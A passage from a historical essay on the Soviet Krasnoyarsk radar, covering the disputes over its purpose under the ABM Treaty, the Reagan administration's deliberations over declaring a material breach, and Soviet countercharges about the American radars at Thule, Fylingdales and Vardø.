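That figure is close to the one in the secret report five months later, which suggests that the newspaper's sources had seen an official assessment. The editorial got some other details wrong. It swapped the locations of two radars, putting Pechora near the Caspian Sea and Gabala in the northwest. It also described all the large Soviet radars as practically identical, although the one at Pushkino had a quite different design.

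Once the location was public, anyone with access to a satellite could photograph the site. In April 1987, Jane's Defence Weekly printed a satellite picture of the radar supplied by a Swedish company, Space Media Network (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1987).

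## Could anyone tell what the radar was for?

By early 1984 the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar was openly disputed. The Soviet government said the radar would track satellites, the CIA thought it was for early warning, and Pentagon officials suspected it would help direct interceptors in a nationwide missile defence. The treaty allowed such a radar at that site only if it was for tracking satellites.

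The station was unfinished and had never emitted a signal, so analysts had to judge it by its size, its location and the direction it faced. These ruled out space tracking as the main purpose and pointed strongly to early warning. But they could not show whether the Soviet Union might later use the radar in a missile defence, which Americans were still arguing about in 1988.

### The power limit

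The treaty's ceiling of three million watt-square metres could not settle the question. According to Podvig, the transmitting antenna of this type of radar is 30 by 40 metres, or 1,200 square metres. It therefore reaches the ceiling at a mean power of

3,000,000 ÷ 1,200 = 2,500 watts

An antenna of 1,200 square meters would reach the treaty's ceiling of 3 million watt-square meters with an average power of 2,500 watts, about what an electric kettle uses. With the 150,000 watts of a PAVE PAWS face, the same antenna would have a potential of 180 million, sixty times the ceiling.

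The exact size of the antenna hardly matters. The Krasnoyarsk transmitter was only two-thirds as high as the one at Pechora, so its antenna may have been smaller than Podvig's general figure. At 800 square metres, the power limit would rise to 3,750 watts. Agreed Statement F also doesn't specify which antenna to count when a radar has two. Counting the much larger receiving antenna would lower the limit to about 470 watts. No useful radar of this class could stay below any of these limits, so the Krasnoyarsk radar's legality depended on its purpose.

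High power doesn't show that a radar is meant for missile defence either. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the power if nothing else changes. A radar needs enormous power to detect warheads 6,000 kilometres away, whether or not anyone plans to shoot them down.

Some of the radar's critics took its power as a sign that it was meant for battle management, although a radar built only for early warning would have been just as powerful. *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, a memorandum that Colin Powell wrote as Reagan's national security adviser in July 1988, enclosed a letter from twenty senators who made this argument. They pointed out that the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar in Safeguard, an American missile defence planned in 1969.

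### Size, direction and tilt

In January 1984 analysts at the National Photographic Interpretation Center compared the station with other Soviet radars of the same general design. Their measurements, in metres, were:

| Radar | Transmitter, length × height | Receiver, length × height | Distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pechora | 45 × 56 | 95 × 86 | 800 |
| Gabala | 45 × 56 | 95 × 86 | 1,200 |
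| Sary-Shagan | 45 × 37 | 95 × 86 | 2,700 |
| Krasnoyarsk | 45 × 37 | 95 × 86 (expected height) | 840 |

The antenna buildings at Krasnoyarsk and Sary-Shagan had the same main dimensions. They differed mainly in their annexes and in the distance between transmitter and receiver.

The match mattered because the purpose of the older radars was much less controversial. CIA analysts had concluded in 1976, long before the dispute over Krasnoyarsk, that the Pechora radar would add to the early-warning coverage of the Hen House network. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* quotes an American statement that Soviet officials had themselves identified radars of this kind as early-warning radars. Soviet officials now said that the Krasnoyarsk radar had a different purpose.

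The first Soviet early-warning radars were modified versions of the Dnestr, a radar designed for space surveillance. Podvig lists the same wavelength and antenna size for the Dnestr and its early-warning successor, so no one could have told the purpose of a radar in that older family from the dimensions of its building. The analysts needed other evidence as well to tell what a radar was for.

The direction of the antennas was stronger evidence of the radar's purpose. They pointed 40 degrees east of north, into the sector that the other early-warning radars left open. There was no obvious reason to point a satellite-tracking radar that way, since satellites cross the sky in many directions, so the match with the gap was unlikely to be a coincidence.

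The analysts also measured how far the antennas leaned back. Each face at Krasnoyarsk was tilted back 20 degrees, so it pointed 20 degrees above the horizon. Hen House early-warning radars had the same tilt, and the analysts calculated that it let them follow warheads from the horizon up to about 65 degrees. This suits a radar meant to detect distant missiles as they rise into view. But many satellites pass higher in the sky. Unlike Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet radars that the analysts classed mainly as satellite trackers had faces at 40, 60 and 80 degrees as well as 20, which together could follow an object right across the sky.

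Tilt was weaker evidence against battle management. The faces of the two battle-management radars near Moscow, which NATO called Dog House and Cat House, leaned back 25 degrees, only five more than at Krasnoyarsk. The four faces of the Pushkino radar, which would guide the interceptors, leaned back 30 degrees. The analysts gave weight to the small difference because all the early-warning antennas they had measured stood at 20 degrees. The tilt is a good clue to what the designers intended, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from using the radar for something else.

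### The Soviet explanation

Soviet officials made their claim specific enough to test. Viktor Starodubov, the Soviet member of the Standing Consultative Commission, said the radar would follow the flights and landings of manned spacecraft launched from Tyuratam and Plesetsk. He said it would also help check that countries were keeping their agreements on the use of outer space.

The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, replied that the radar could not see these spacecraft enter orbit or land. American analysts had found that it would not improve existing coverage of orbits inclined by up to 70 degrees to the equator. The newspaper article that reported this exchange mistakenly put the launch sites east of Krasnoyarsk. Both sites are far to the west, behind the radar, which faces northeast. This makes the Soviet explanation harder to believe.

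Critics of the Reagan administration also doubted that the Soviet Union had built the radar for ordinary satellite tracking. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), John Pike and Jonathan Rich estimated that the radar could track fewer than 10 per cent of the satellites then in orbit. The large radars at Moscow already covered those satellites.

Pike and Rich did not accept early warning or missile defence either, and suggested that the radar would guide weapons against satellites. The existing Soviet anti-satellite weapon had to manoeuvre into an orbit that met its target's, which could take up to three hours. Soviet engineers were trying to cut this to perhaps 30 minutes with a more direct climb, and the attack would then take place above Soviet territory, in view of a radar at Krasnoyarsk. The dates also fitted, because a heat-seeking version of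 the weapon had managed one partial success in six tests since December 1976, and the Soviet Union might have wanted an alternative guided from the ground. The treaty permitted radars for tracking satellites, whatever the purpose of the tracking, so such a radar could have been legal.

This theory was ingenious but rested partly on a mistake. Working from published sources, Pike and Rich thought that the radars at Pechora and Krasnoyarsk were smaller versions of the missile-defence radar at Pushkino, so they didn't take Krasnoyarsk's similarity to Pechora as a sign that it was for early warning. Classified images showed that the Pushkino radar had a quite different design from the other two. Votintsev's later account of the Krasnoyarsk radar's purpose also counts against the theory, since his command included the space-defence troops.

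Some officials with access to secret intelligence were also reluctant to dismiss the Soviet explanation. Gelb (1985), in *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar*, reported that British experts had asked for the American data and, in January 1985, reached the preliminary view that space tracking was "plausible" and battle management "unlikely". Some American experts also could not rule out space tracking. They noted that PAVE PAWS also followed objects in space, and that the radar's position might suit the orbits of future Soviet satellites. Even these sceptics thought early warning was the most likely explanation.

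Their doubts were about what the radar could do, but the treaty's exemption depended on its purpose. Any powerful early-warning radar can follow some satellites. If that were enough to make it a space-tracking radar, a government could put one anywhere, and Article VI's limits on location would have no effect. The exemption makes sense only if it is limited to radars whose main purpose is space tracking.

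Reading it this way means judging the builder's intentions, so the Federation of American Scientists described the whole dispute as "a question of the interpretation of intent". That was a fair description of the legal problem, but it understated the evidence. Even without a Soviet admission, it was clear that the radar was badly placed for the tasks Starodubov had named and well placed to close the gap in Soviet early warning.

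### What the inland site cost

The best objection to the claim that the radar was for early warning was that an inland radar detects an attack late. Because the Earth curves, the lowest altitude visible at a distance of 4,000 kilometres is about 1,500 kilometres. This is R × (1/cos 0.628 − 1), where R is the Earth's radius and 0.628 is the distance divided by R. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, which lowers this altitude a little.

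| Ground distance from the radar (km) | Lowest visible altitude (km) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 330 |
| 3,000 | 780 |
| 4,000 | 1,500 |
| 5,000 | 2,630 |

For comparison, consider how high a missile flies. On the path that needs the least energy to cover a ground distance L, its greatest altitude is roughly

H = (R/2) × (sin(L/2R) + cos(L/2R) − 1)

A missile on a minimum-energy path never rises above about 1,320 kilometres, the peak height reached by one that travels a quarter of the way round the Earth. The Krasnoyarsk radar could therefore not have seen such a missile until it was within about 3,800 kilometres. The radar faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, so a missile launched from the Pacific would already have been over or near land when it came into view.

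Short flights would have been even harder to detect. Pike and Rich noted that missiles fired from the Bering Sea at targets in eastern Siberia would stay below the radar's horizon for the whole flight. The geometry supports this, because a missile flying 2,000 kilometres on the path that takes the least energy rises to about 460 kilometres, and the radar could not detect anything that low at a distance of 3,000 kilometres. They joked that "late warning radar" might be a better name. They argued that a port such as Tiksi on the Arctic coast or Komsomolsk in the Far East would have been a better site for early warning.

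American officials put the loss of warning time at about six minutes. Gelb reported that the Soviet leadership would otherwise have had about 22 minutes' warning of a missile launched from a submarine. Senior members of the administration argued that nobody would give up more than a quarter of that time for an early-warning radar, so this one must be part of a missile defence. The twenty senators made the same argument to Reagan in 1988.

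Sixteen minutes' notice would still have been very valuable to a government that otherwise had a gap in its radar coverage. Late detection would also have hurt a missile defence, whose operators need time to work out where the warheads are going and launch interceptors. The harm would depend on the design, because a radar close to the missile fields it protects can manage with a shorter view than one that has to find the attack first. The lost minutes alone therefore could not show that missile defence was the real purpose.

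Several administration analysts had a simpler explanation in 1985. They thought Soviet planners had wanted to cover the northern Pacific but had chosen a site near a railway so that they could maintain the station. One analyst said the planners would then "hope they could pass it off as a space-tracker". Soviet officers later gave much the same reasons. The analysts were less reliable about earlier stations, telling Gelb that Moscow had already built two in the tundra and been unable to maintain them. Neither appears in Podvig's history of the network.

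### Could it direct interceptors?

Pentagon officials stressed that the radar might be a "long lead time element", according to Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*. They meant a part of a missile defence that has to be started early because it takes a long time to build. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called such radars "the foundation for any system of territorial defense". The Pentagon feared a breakout with the radars already in place, the same fear that lay behind the treaty's radar rules.

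In this scenario, the Krasnoyarsk radar would have detected the warheads, estimated their paths and passed the data to smaller radars beside the interceptors. The smaller radars would have done the final tracking, so the Krasnoyarsk radar wouldn't have guided the interceptors itself. The Soviet Union already divided the work in a similar way around Moscow. US officials admitted that there were no interceptors near Krasnoyarsk but pointed out that the Soviet Union could add them.

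The radar's long wavelength would have limited the data it could pass on. A radar beam spreads by roughly

width = distance × wavelength ÷ width of the antenna

Podvig says this type of radar has a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 metres and a receiving antenna 80 metres across. Its beam would be about 40 to 50 kilometres wide at a distance of 2,000 kilometres. He gives the Pushkino radar a wavelength of about a centimetre and a receiving antenna 16 metres across, so its beam is little more than a kilometre wide at the same distance. A radar can locate a single object more precisely than the width of its beam. But if a warhead and several decoys are in the beam at almost the same distance, the radar has trouble telling them apart.

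The radar's position was also awkward for defending missile fields. The Soviet fields that people suggested it might protect, such as Uzhur and Aleysk, lay behind it, to the south and southwest. It could have given the defenders early data on warheads approaching from the northeast, but it would have lost sight of them once they flew over the station. Missiles fired from the Indian Ocean would have come from behind the radar. An American radar designed to guide interceptors around missile fields had four faces to cover every direction, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, while the Soviet station had only one.

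Pike and Rich went too far when they also called the radar ill-suited to missiles coming over the Arctic. Due north was 40 degrees from the centre of its 110-degree field of view, and so inside it. An antenna of this type works less well towards the edges of its field, but it could still have detected missiles from that direction.

Senator William Proxmire asked the CIA whether the radar was much use for battle management. Robert Gates, then head of the agency's analysis, replied in writing. Gershwin, the national intelligence officer for strategic programmes, later circulated the published answers with his own testimony from the same June 1985 hearing (Gershwin 1986). According to Gordon, Gates's answer was the fullest account yet published of secret assessments of the radar's weaknesses.

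Gates wrote that radars of this kind were large, fixed and "vulnerable to direct attack". An attacker could try to destroy a few of them first and leave the interceptors without good data. Nuclear explosions might also black out a radar by filling the upper atmosphere with electrically charged gas, which absorbs and bends radio waves, especially at long wavelengths. He concluded that people would always question the value of a defence that relied on "a few, potentially quite vulnerable facilities".

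Gates still saw grounds for the Pentagon's concern. He thought the Soviet Union would use this network of radars to support any widespread missile defence it deployed in the next several years. He also noted that, by the treaty negotiators' reasoning about exposed border radars, the inland site made the Krasnoyarsk radar more suitable for battle management. He wrote that analysts disagreed about how suitable these radars were, but did not say which side was right.

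The radar's vulnerability to attack mattered less if the defence was meant to protect missiles rather than cities. Michael Lewis argued in The Christian Science Monitor that the radar might survive long enough to help save a significant number of land-based missiles, although it could not protect cities. A defence of missile silos can let many warheads through and still preserve enough missiles for a counterattack. Sceptics in Washington replied that the Soviet builders had not protected the station against attack. Administration officials said the Soviets could add protection later.

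These disagreements did not simply set the CIA against the Pentagon. The CIA had put early warning in the subtitle of its 14-page study of May 1986. In *The Soviets and SDI*, a speech that November, Gates (1986) also described the radar as part of the early-warning network and called the space-tracking claim "preposterous". He warned that the radars and other Soviet projects together suggested that Moscow might be preparing a nationwide defence. He sounded more alarmed than in the written answer to Proxmire, but he was now arguing publicly for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme, so the speech is better evidence of how the administration used the radar to make its case than of any new discovery about it.

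### A violation on either reading

The United States could find a violation without settling this argument. Space tracking was no longer credible as the radar's main purpose, and the radar was illegal under both explanations that most officials still took seriously.

Gershwin told the Senate hearing that the treaty forbade a radar with an early-warning function at that site, whether or not there was a nationwide missile defence for it to serve. He also said that such radars would be important to the Soviet Union for early warning alone. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Gelb that senior officials were "unanimous" in calling the radar a violation, though experts disagreed about battle management.

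Whether the radar would ever support interceptors depended partly on its computers, which satellites could not photograph. Gershwin thought the computers that processed a radar's data were among the most important parts of any battle-management system. They had to sort out many objects and pass on accurate tracks quickly. He believed the Soviet Union could build computers good enough for this, but said it was hard to tell whether it had. Pike and Rich, who disagreed with the administration about almost everything else, also thought the computers determined what such a radar could do. The Soviet Union could have installed or improved them after the building was finished, with little change visible from above.

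The rest of a nationwide defence would have been harder to hide. Gershwin's office estimated that protecting many important sites across the country would take well over 1,000 interceptor launchers, perhaps a few thousand. The treaty then allowed 100, and the CIA had no direct evidence that Moscow intended to exceed that.

The question was still open in August 1987, when Staples (1987), the executive secretary of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, circulated *Response to Senator Helms' Soviet ABM Compliance Questions*, which contained draft answers for other government departments to check. Jesse Helms, one of the Senate's most persistent critics of Soviet compliance, had asserted that the government regarded all the new radars as battle-management radars. According to the draft, the government had made no such finding. The radars would be technically capable of supporting a widespread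 missile defence, but there were "uncertainties and differences of view" about how suitable they were.

The draft put the chance of a widespread deployment in the late 1980s or early 1990s at roughly 10 per cent. It estimated that a new ABM radar would take at least three to five years to build and bring into operation, and a launch complex two to five years. The 10 per cent figure was a judgement about what Soviet leaders would decide, and better pictures of Krasnoyarsk would not have made it much more accurate.

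In September 1987 a group of American congressmen and technical advisers reported on a visit to the station. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), they found it shoddily built and at least two years from completion, and thought it would probably never be usable in missile defence. A State Department spokesman replied that the radar was still a violation. Both could be right, because the treaty banned inland early-warning radars, even badly built ones.

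## What did Washington do once it had found the violation?

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked what would happen after a government was caught cheating, while most people working on arms control were asking how to catch one. He wrote that a government that expects detection may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He had made the same argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a 1960 study for the RAND Corporation.

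According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected protests and economic sanctions to fade, partly because the public forgets quickly and partly because the injured government often has other plans that it does not want to spoil. The injured government could also take "restorative" military measures, which would put it where it would have been without the agreement. These deter poorly, because a violator gains if it escapes notice and is no worse off than before if it is caught. Punitive measures would leave the violator worse off, but the injured government would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Iklé doubted that governments would be willing to do both.

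The Reagan administration had a fairly good chance to prove him wrong. It found the Krasnoyarsk radar about five years before the station was due to start working, and almost everyone in Washington came to agree that the radar was illegal.

### From a private complaint to a public charge

General Ellis, the American commissioner, raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983 and asked the Soviet Union to stop building until the two governments had settled the dispute. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reports that Starodubov, his Soviet counterpart, refused, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar was for space tracking. The Commission had no power to order a halt. A halt was the most useful thing Ellis could have won, because every month of construction used up some of the warning time that the treaty's radar rules protected.

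By the summer of 1988, American officials had raised the radar at eight Commission meetings in a row. One secretary of defense, whom Roberts quotes, called the Commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". This was unfair, because the Commission had probably helped to end the Soviet air-defence tests of the early 1970s. But it had no answer when the Soviet government simply repeated its explanation.

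The administration went public on 23 January 1984, when Reagan sent Congress a report it had requested on Soviet compliance. The report found that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library 1984). In the next report, of 1 February 1985, Reagan dropped the qualification (Reagan Library 1985). He wrote that the Soviet Union had not satisfactorily explained the issues in the first report and had done too little to correct them, but he cited no new discovery at the site.

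The radar was one of seven issues in the 1984 report, and some of the others were much weaker. On Soviet nuclear tests, the administration found a "likely" violation while admitting that its evidence was ambiguous. It also accused the Soviet Union of involvement in the use of toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Roberts writes that the administration failed to build support for this "Yellow Rain" charge, and that many allies concluded they could not trust American evidence. Listing the radar with these doubtful charges made the strong case against it easier to dismiss. Some critics already suspected that the administration was complaining about the ABM Treaty to loosen it for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

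None of this stopped construction. Reagan (1987) told Congress in his March report, *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, that the radar had appeared complete from the outside in 1986, the year American photo interpreters had forecast when they first studied the site.

### Leaving one agreement and withholding another

The administration's toughest step concerned other treaties. On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the limits on offensive missiles and bombers in the SALT agreements. His main reason was the "continuing pattern" of Soviet violations, including the radar. The United States exceeded the SALT II limits on 28 November, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

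Reagan's decision to stop observing the SALT II limits came closer than any other American response to the military penalties Iklé had in mind, but it was mild. The Senate had never approved SALT II, which would in any case have expired at the end of 1985. Reagan also promised not to deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, as long as the threat did not change significantly. The decision freed the Soviet Union from the same limits. Moscow rejected his invitation to agree on mutual restraint, and by early 1987 it had begun building three more radars of the Krasnoyarsk type, at lawful sites on the border.

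On 17 February 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution that called the radar "a clear violation" and urged the Soviet Union to dismantle it. Senators who wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty could support the resolution as easily as those who disliked the treaty. In the same year the House of Representatives voted unanimously that the radar was a violation. A president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the Senate approves it, so Moscow could see that a new arms agreement would face opposition there while the radar stood.

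By the summer of 1988, the administration had made dismantling the radar a formal condition for concluding either of two agreements it was negotiating with the Soviet Union: START, a treaty to make deep cuts in long-range nuclear weapons, and a separate agreement on missile defences and weapons in space. Reagan's instructions to his negotiators that August, in *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which the State Department later published, specified that the Soviet Union would have to demolish both main buildings and blow up their foundations. Removing the equipment would not be enough, since workers could refit an empty building much faster than they could put up a new one.

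The United States had a military reason to link the radar to START in particular. A missile defence matters more when the attacker has fewer warheads. A defence that can stop 1,000 warheads stops a tenth of a force of 10,000 but a fifth of a force of 5,000. The United States therefore did not want to cut its missiles while the Soviet Union might be laying the base for a nationwide defence. It was less strict about other weapons, and in December 1987, with the radar still standing, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of shorter-range missiles.

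### The argument over two words

The ABM Treaty required a review every five years, and the next was due by 2 October 1988, so the administration had to decide whether to call the radar a "material breach". Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that means violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Such a breach entitles the other party to suspend all or part of the treaty, or to end it.

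Reagan already called the radar a significant violation of a central element of the treaty, so calling it a "material breach" would have changed the description little. Before the decisive meeting, Powell, the national security adviser, explained the legal difference to him. The United States could already respond in any way that stayed within the treaty's limits, but it would first have to declare a material breach if it wanted to go beyond them by suspending some of the treaty's provisions.

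The president's senior advisers met for 43 minutes on 6 July 1988. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show that most of those who spoke favoured a declaration, although they differed over timing. Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, said that "verification is worthless without compliance" and argued that if Reagan would not make the charge, no future president would. Powell's briefing paper made the same argument, noting that later violations would probably be less clear-cut than this one.

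By then the Soviet Union had announced a halt to construction, in October 1987, and the CIA could see no serious work at the site. Edwin Meese, the attorney general, thought this made no difference. He said a burglar who climbs in through a window and out again has still committed a crime. William Burns, who would lead the delegation to the review, wanted to press Soviet officials to take the radar down by threatening that Reagan would declare a breach if they refused.

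The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed declaring a material breach. Max Kampelman, an arms negotiator, called "material breach" magic words that would signal an intention to leave the treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz, who was travelling in Asia, sent his objections in a message enclosed with Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* of August 1988. Shultz called a declaration "bad policy and bad politics". He argued that the Soviet Union was better placed than the United States to build missile defences quickly, so it would gain more if the treaty collapsed. Ellis, who had made the first complaint to Starodubov five years earlier, also advised against a declaration.

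The opponents also had a legal argument. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, held that there could be no material breach until the radar was operational, and General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, agreed. The treaty's text gives this some support, because its clause on unfinished radars covers only ABM radars. But the rule was supposed to give the other side years of warning, which it would lose if a party could build the whole station as long as it did not switch it on. Herres replied that a single radar added little to the danger of breakout, and that the Soviet Union would still need time to calibrate it after switching it on.

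Nobody had a response ready, and that decided the matter. Before the Moscow summit in the spring of 1988, Powell had described the possible American actions as "as yet undetermined", and they were still undetermined in July. He told the meeting that no one was advising Reagan to suspend any part of the treaty and that "we are kind of short on programmatic responses", meaning changes to American weapons programmes. Only William Graham, the president's science adviser, openly questioned whether the treaty was worth keeping. He thought it held back the United States more than the Soviet Union.

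Three members of the National Security Council staff predicted that if Reagan made the declaration anyway, reporters would ask what had prompted it, since nothing at the site had changed (Heiser, Tobey and Linhard, in *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard*). Reporters would then ask what the United States was going to do, and officials would end up listing the things it was not going to do. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs might have to tell Congress that the chiefs did not consider the unfinished radar militarily significant. Sofaer worried that if the United States declared a breach and then did nothing, it might find it politically harder to act later.

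Reagan took the staff's advice. In *National Security Decision Directive 312*, issued in early August, he told the delegation to warn that the United States might declare a material breach after the review. He also ordered the Pentagon to identify possible responses by 1 November. The White House made the threat public on 8 August (Reagan Library 1988).

The review opened in Geneva on 24 August and ended a week later without an agreement. Soviet negotiators proposed several ways of keeping the building, and the Americans rejected them all. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the United States now publicly called new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar was gone.

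### Eleven possible responses

Late in 1988 Carlucci sent the White House the Pentagon's study (Carlucci, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci*). It set out eleven options, eight of them military programmes. The United States could keep some missile submarines and bombers that it had planned to retire, deploy 50 more Minuteman missiles, or develop decoys and other aids for getting warheads past a defence. It could also speed up parts of SDI or build a limited missile defence at one site or several. The three policy options were to skip a session of the Standing Consultative Commission, to stop applying treaty limits to sensors in space, and to relax restrictions on SDI.

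The Pentagon judged each option by thirteen criteria, including cost, speed, proportionality and leverage over Moscow. No option met all thirteen. The additional offensive weapons would have cost a lot and added little to American strength. A major SDI experiment could not take place for two years. The Pentagon refused to take money from its existing programmes, and Carlucci saw little chance that Congress would provide more. His staff had already rejected a proposal to delay retiring two Poseidon submarines, because both would run out of fuel during 1989.

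Carlucci conceded that some of the options might look disproportionate to a single unfinished radar. He also wrote that they would fail to counter a nationwide Soviet defence if one appeared, and that countering it would probably take ten times the effort. The radar was worrying because of that possible defence. Iklé had expected governments to balk at the cost of punishing a violation, but in this case the Pentagon could not even find a good way to restore the balance.

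The study did clarify that, in the Pentagon's view, the United States did not have to declare a material breach to take a proportionate countermeasure that would otherwise break the treaty. If that was right, the label the advisers had fought over in July mattered less than most of them had assumed. Carlucci judged that Reagan had already chosen the most fitting political response by refusing to conclude START.

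Reagan never declared the radar a material breach. On 18 January 1989, two days before leaving office, he noted in his diary that "we do not have time" to change the charge, according to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records. His successor, George H. W. Bush, inherited the condition on START.

### Thule, Fylingdales and Vardø

The Soviet Union had complaints of its own. The most serious concerned American early-warning stations at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in northern England. Both dated from the early 1960s, and in the 1980s the United States began replacing their radars with large phased arrays. Soviet officials said this broke the treaty.

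The Soviets had a reasonable case on the wording. Article VI allows new early-warning radars only on the edge of a party's own territory, facing outward, and neither Greenland nor Yorkshire is American territory. The United States argued that the rule covers only radars deployed "in the future", and that these stations were already there in 1972. But the treaty does not expressly permit a party to replace an old early-warning radar with a much more capable one. The new radar at Fylingdales would also have three faces covering the whole horizon, so it arguably would not meet the requirement to face outward.

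The complaint was much weaker as an answer to the charge about Krasnoyarsk. Thule and Fylingdales are thousands of kilometres from most American cities and missile fields. Their radars could give early warning of an attack but could not follow the warheads all the way to their targets, as an inland radar might. The United States had also been open about the stations' purpose, so the two governments disagreed only about what the treaty allowed. Over Krasnoyarsk they disagreed about the facts as well, because the Soviet explanation was untrue.

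The countercharge still influenced American policy. Herres warned in July 1988 that if the United States declared a material breach, the Soviet Union might tear down its radar and then put "extreme pressure" on Washington to do the same at Thule and Fylingdales. CIA director William Webster also expected Moscow to bring up the two stations. The delegation to the August review had orders to refuse any trade. This was sensible because trading a clear violation for two arguable ones would have rewarded the Soviet Union for building in the wrong place. But it would have been fairer to treat the legal question about the two stations as a real one.

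During the review, on 25 August, the Soviet delegation surprised Washington by expressing concern about a radar at Vardø, in the far northeast of Norway, which it said had begun transmitting in 1987. The delegates said its signals resembled those of ABM radars that the United States had tested at Kwajalein in the Pacific. An *Editorial Note* in the State Department's records quotes Robert Linhard, the White House official overseeing the talks, as writing that his staff were trying to find out what the radar was. State Department colleagues told the US delegation not to mention it in its reports because it was sensitive.

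The dispute resumed in 2000, after a second, larger radar, Globus II, had been installed at Vardø. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty* reported that the United States had built Globus II, tested it in California and handed it to Norway's military intelligence service. The radar stood about 60 kilometres from the Russian border. Russian officers said it was there to watch their missile tests and would become part of an American missile defence. American and Norwegian officials said it tracked space debris, but Norway's defence minister declined to discuss its intelligence work, which was classified.

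Theodore Postol, a radar specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the Russians had the better argument. He said Globus II could follow warheads and decoys for 10 to 15 minutes and record how they appeared on radar, which would help missile-defence designers. He also thought a debris radar would make more sense nearer the equator. That point is not conclusive, because satellites in polar orbits pass over the far north on every circuit. But it would be surprising if an intelligence service had put a powerful radar beside Russia's northern test range and submarine bases only to track debris.

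Even if the Russians were right about the missile tests, that alone would not have made the radar illegal. The treaty protected each side's technical means of checking on the other, and following missile tests is one of them. Globus II also has a steerable dish, so the power limit on phased-array radars did not apply to it. The United States would have violated the treaty if it had used the radar as part of an ABM system, since both parties were barred from placing ABM components abroad. Outsiders could not rule that out from the radar's appearance, and Russia did not plan to ask for an inspection. The legal case was weaker than the one against Krasnoyarsk, but Russia now had to decide, much as the United States had in 1983, whether to believe the owner's claim that a powerful radar was for tracking objects in space.

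### Which pressure worked, and what it cost

The Soviet Union kept building the radar after the private complaint, the public findings of 1984 and 1985, and the American departure from SALT II. It stopped in October 1987, when both governments wanted a START agreement and Congress had made clear that the radar was an obstacle to one. In July 1988 Shultz told Reagan that Soviet leaders had hinted to both of them that they might tear down the radar as part of such an agreement. This is the best evidence that withholding START was effective, because the Soviet leaders themselves had linked the radar's removal to the agreement.

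The evidence is limited. Moscow may have given up little by halting work, since bad weather had damaged the station and the CIA thought it was three to four years from being operational. The radar was also still standing when Reagan left office. There is less evidence that the threat to declare a material breach worked, since Washington pressed it for a week in Geneva and got no commitment to demolish anything.

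Iklé had worried that a wronged government would let a violation pass to protect a more promising policy. START was such a policy, but the United States was able to use it as leverage because the Soviet Union also wanted START. This method was slow, which was acceptable for an unfinished radar that posed no immediate danger. It would have been much less useful against a violation that gave the Soviet Union an advantage within months.

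Refusing to sign START did Washington little harm in 1988, because the treaty was not ready anyway. The political damage at home was greater. In June, according to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's records, some officials wanted to postpone the ABM review because they feared a fight at the Republican convention unless the administration hardened its charges. Twenty senators, four of them Democrats, pressed Reagan to declare a material breach. His congressional adviser doubted that most House members knew what "material breach" meant, and warned that if Reagan declared one, Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, would hold hearings lasting at least a month.

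Roberts argues that Cold War disputes like this one let two extremes dominate American arms control policy. One side took every violation as proof that treaties with Moscow were a delusion, while the other assumed that anyone alleging a violation wanted to wreck the treaties. He blames this division for some of the later difficulty in getting arms agreements through the Senate. The Krasnoyarsk radar can't explain all of that difficulty, and the vote of 93 to 2 shows that strong evidence could still get both sides to agree that a violation had occurred. They still disagreed about what to do. Graham told Reagan that advancing SDI would require "a transition out of the ABM Treaty", while Shultz wanted the radar gone so that the treaty could survive.

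## Why did Moscow admit the violation in 1989?

By the end of 1986 a Soviet arms control specialist had conceded in writing that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty. For most of the next three years, Soviet diplomats tried to trade the radar, first for concessions on American radars and then for a promise that the United States would stay in the treaty. They finally gave it up without getting anything in return, probably mainly because they wanted a strategic arms treaty, which Washington would not conclude while the radar stood. But Washington's formal condition was demolition, so the desire for a treaty does not by itself explain why Moscow also publicly admitted the violation.

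### What officials wrote in private

Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee's arms control specialist, kept thousands of pages of documents that are now at the Hoover Institution in California. According to the Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*, the documents include material from the two bodies that dealt with arms control in Moscow, a working group known as the Five and a more senior group known as the Big Five.

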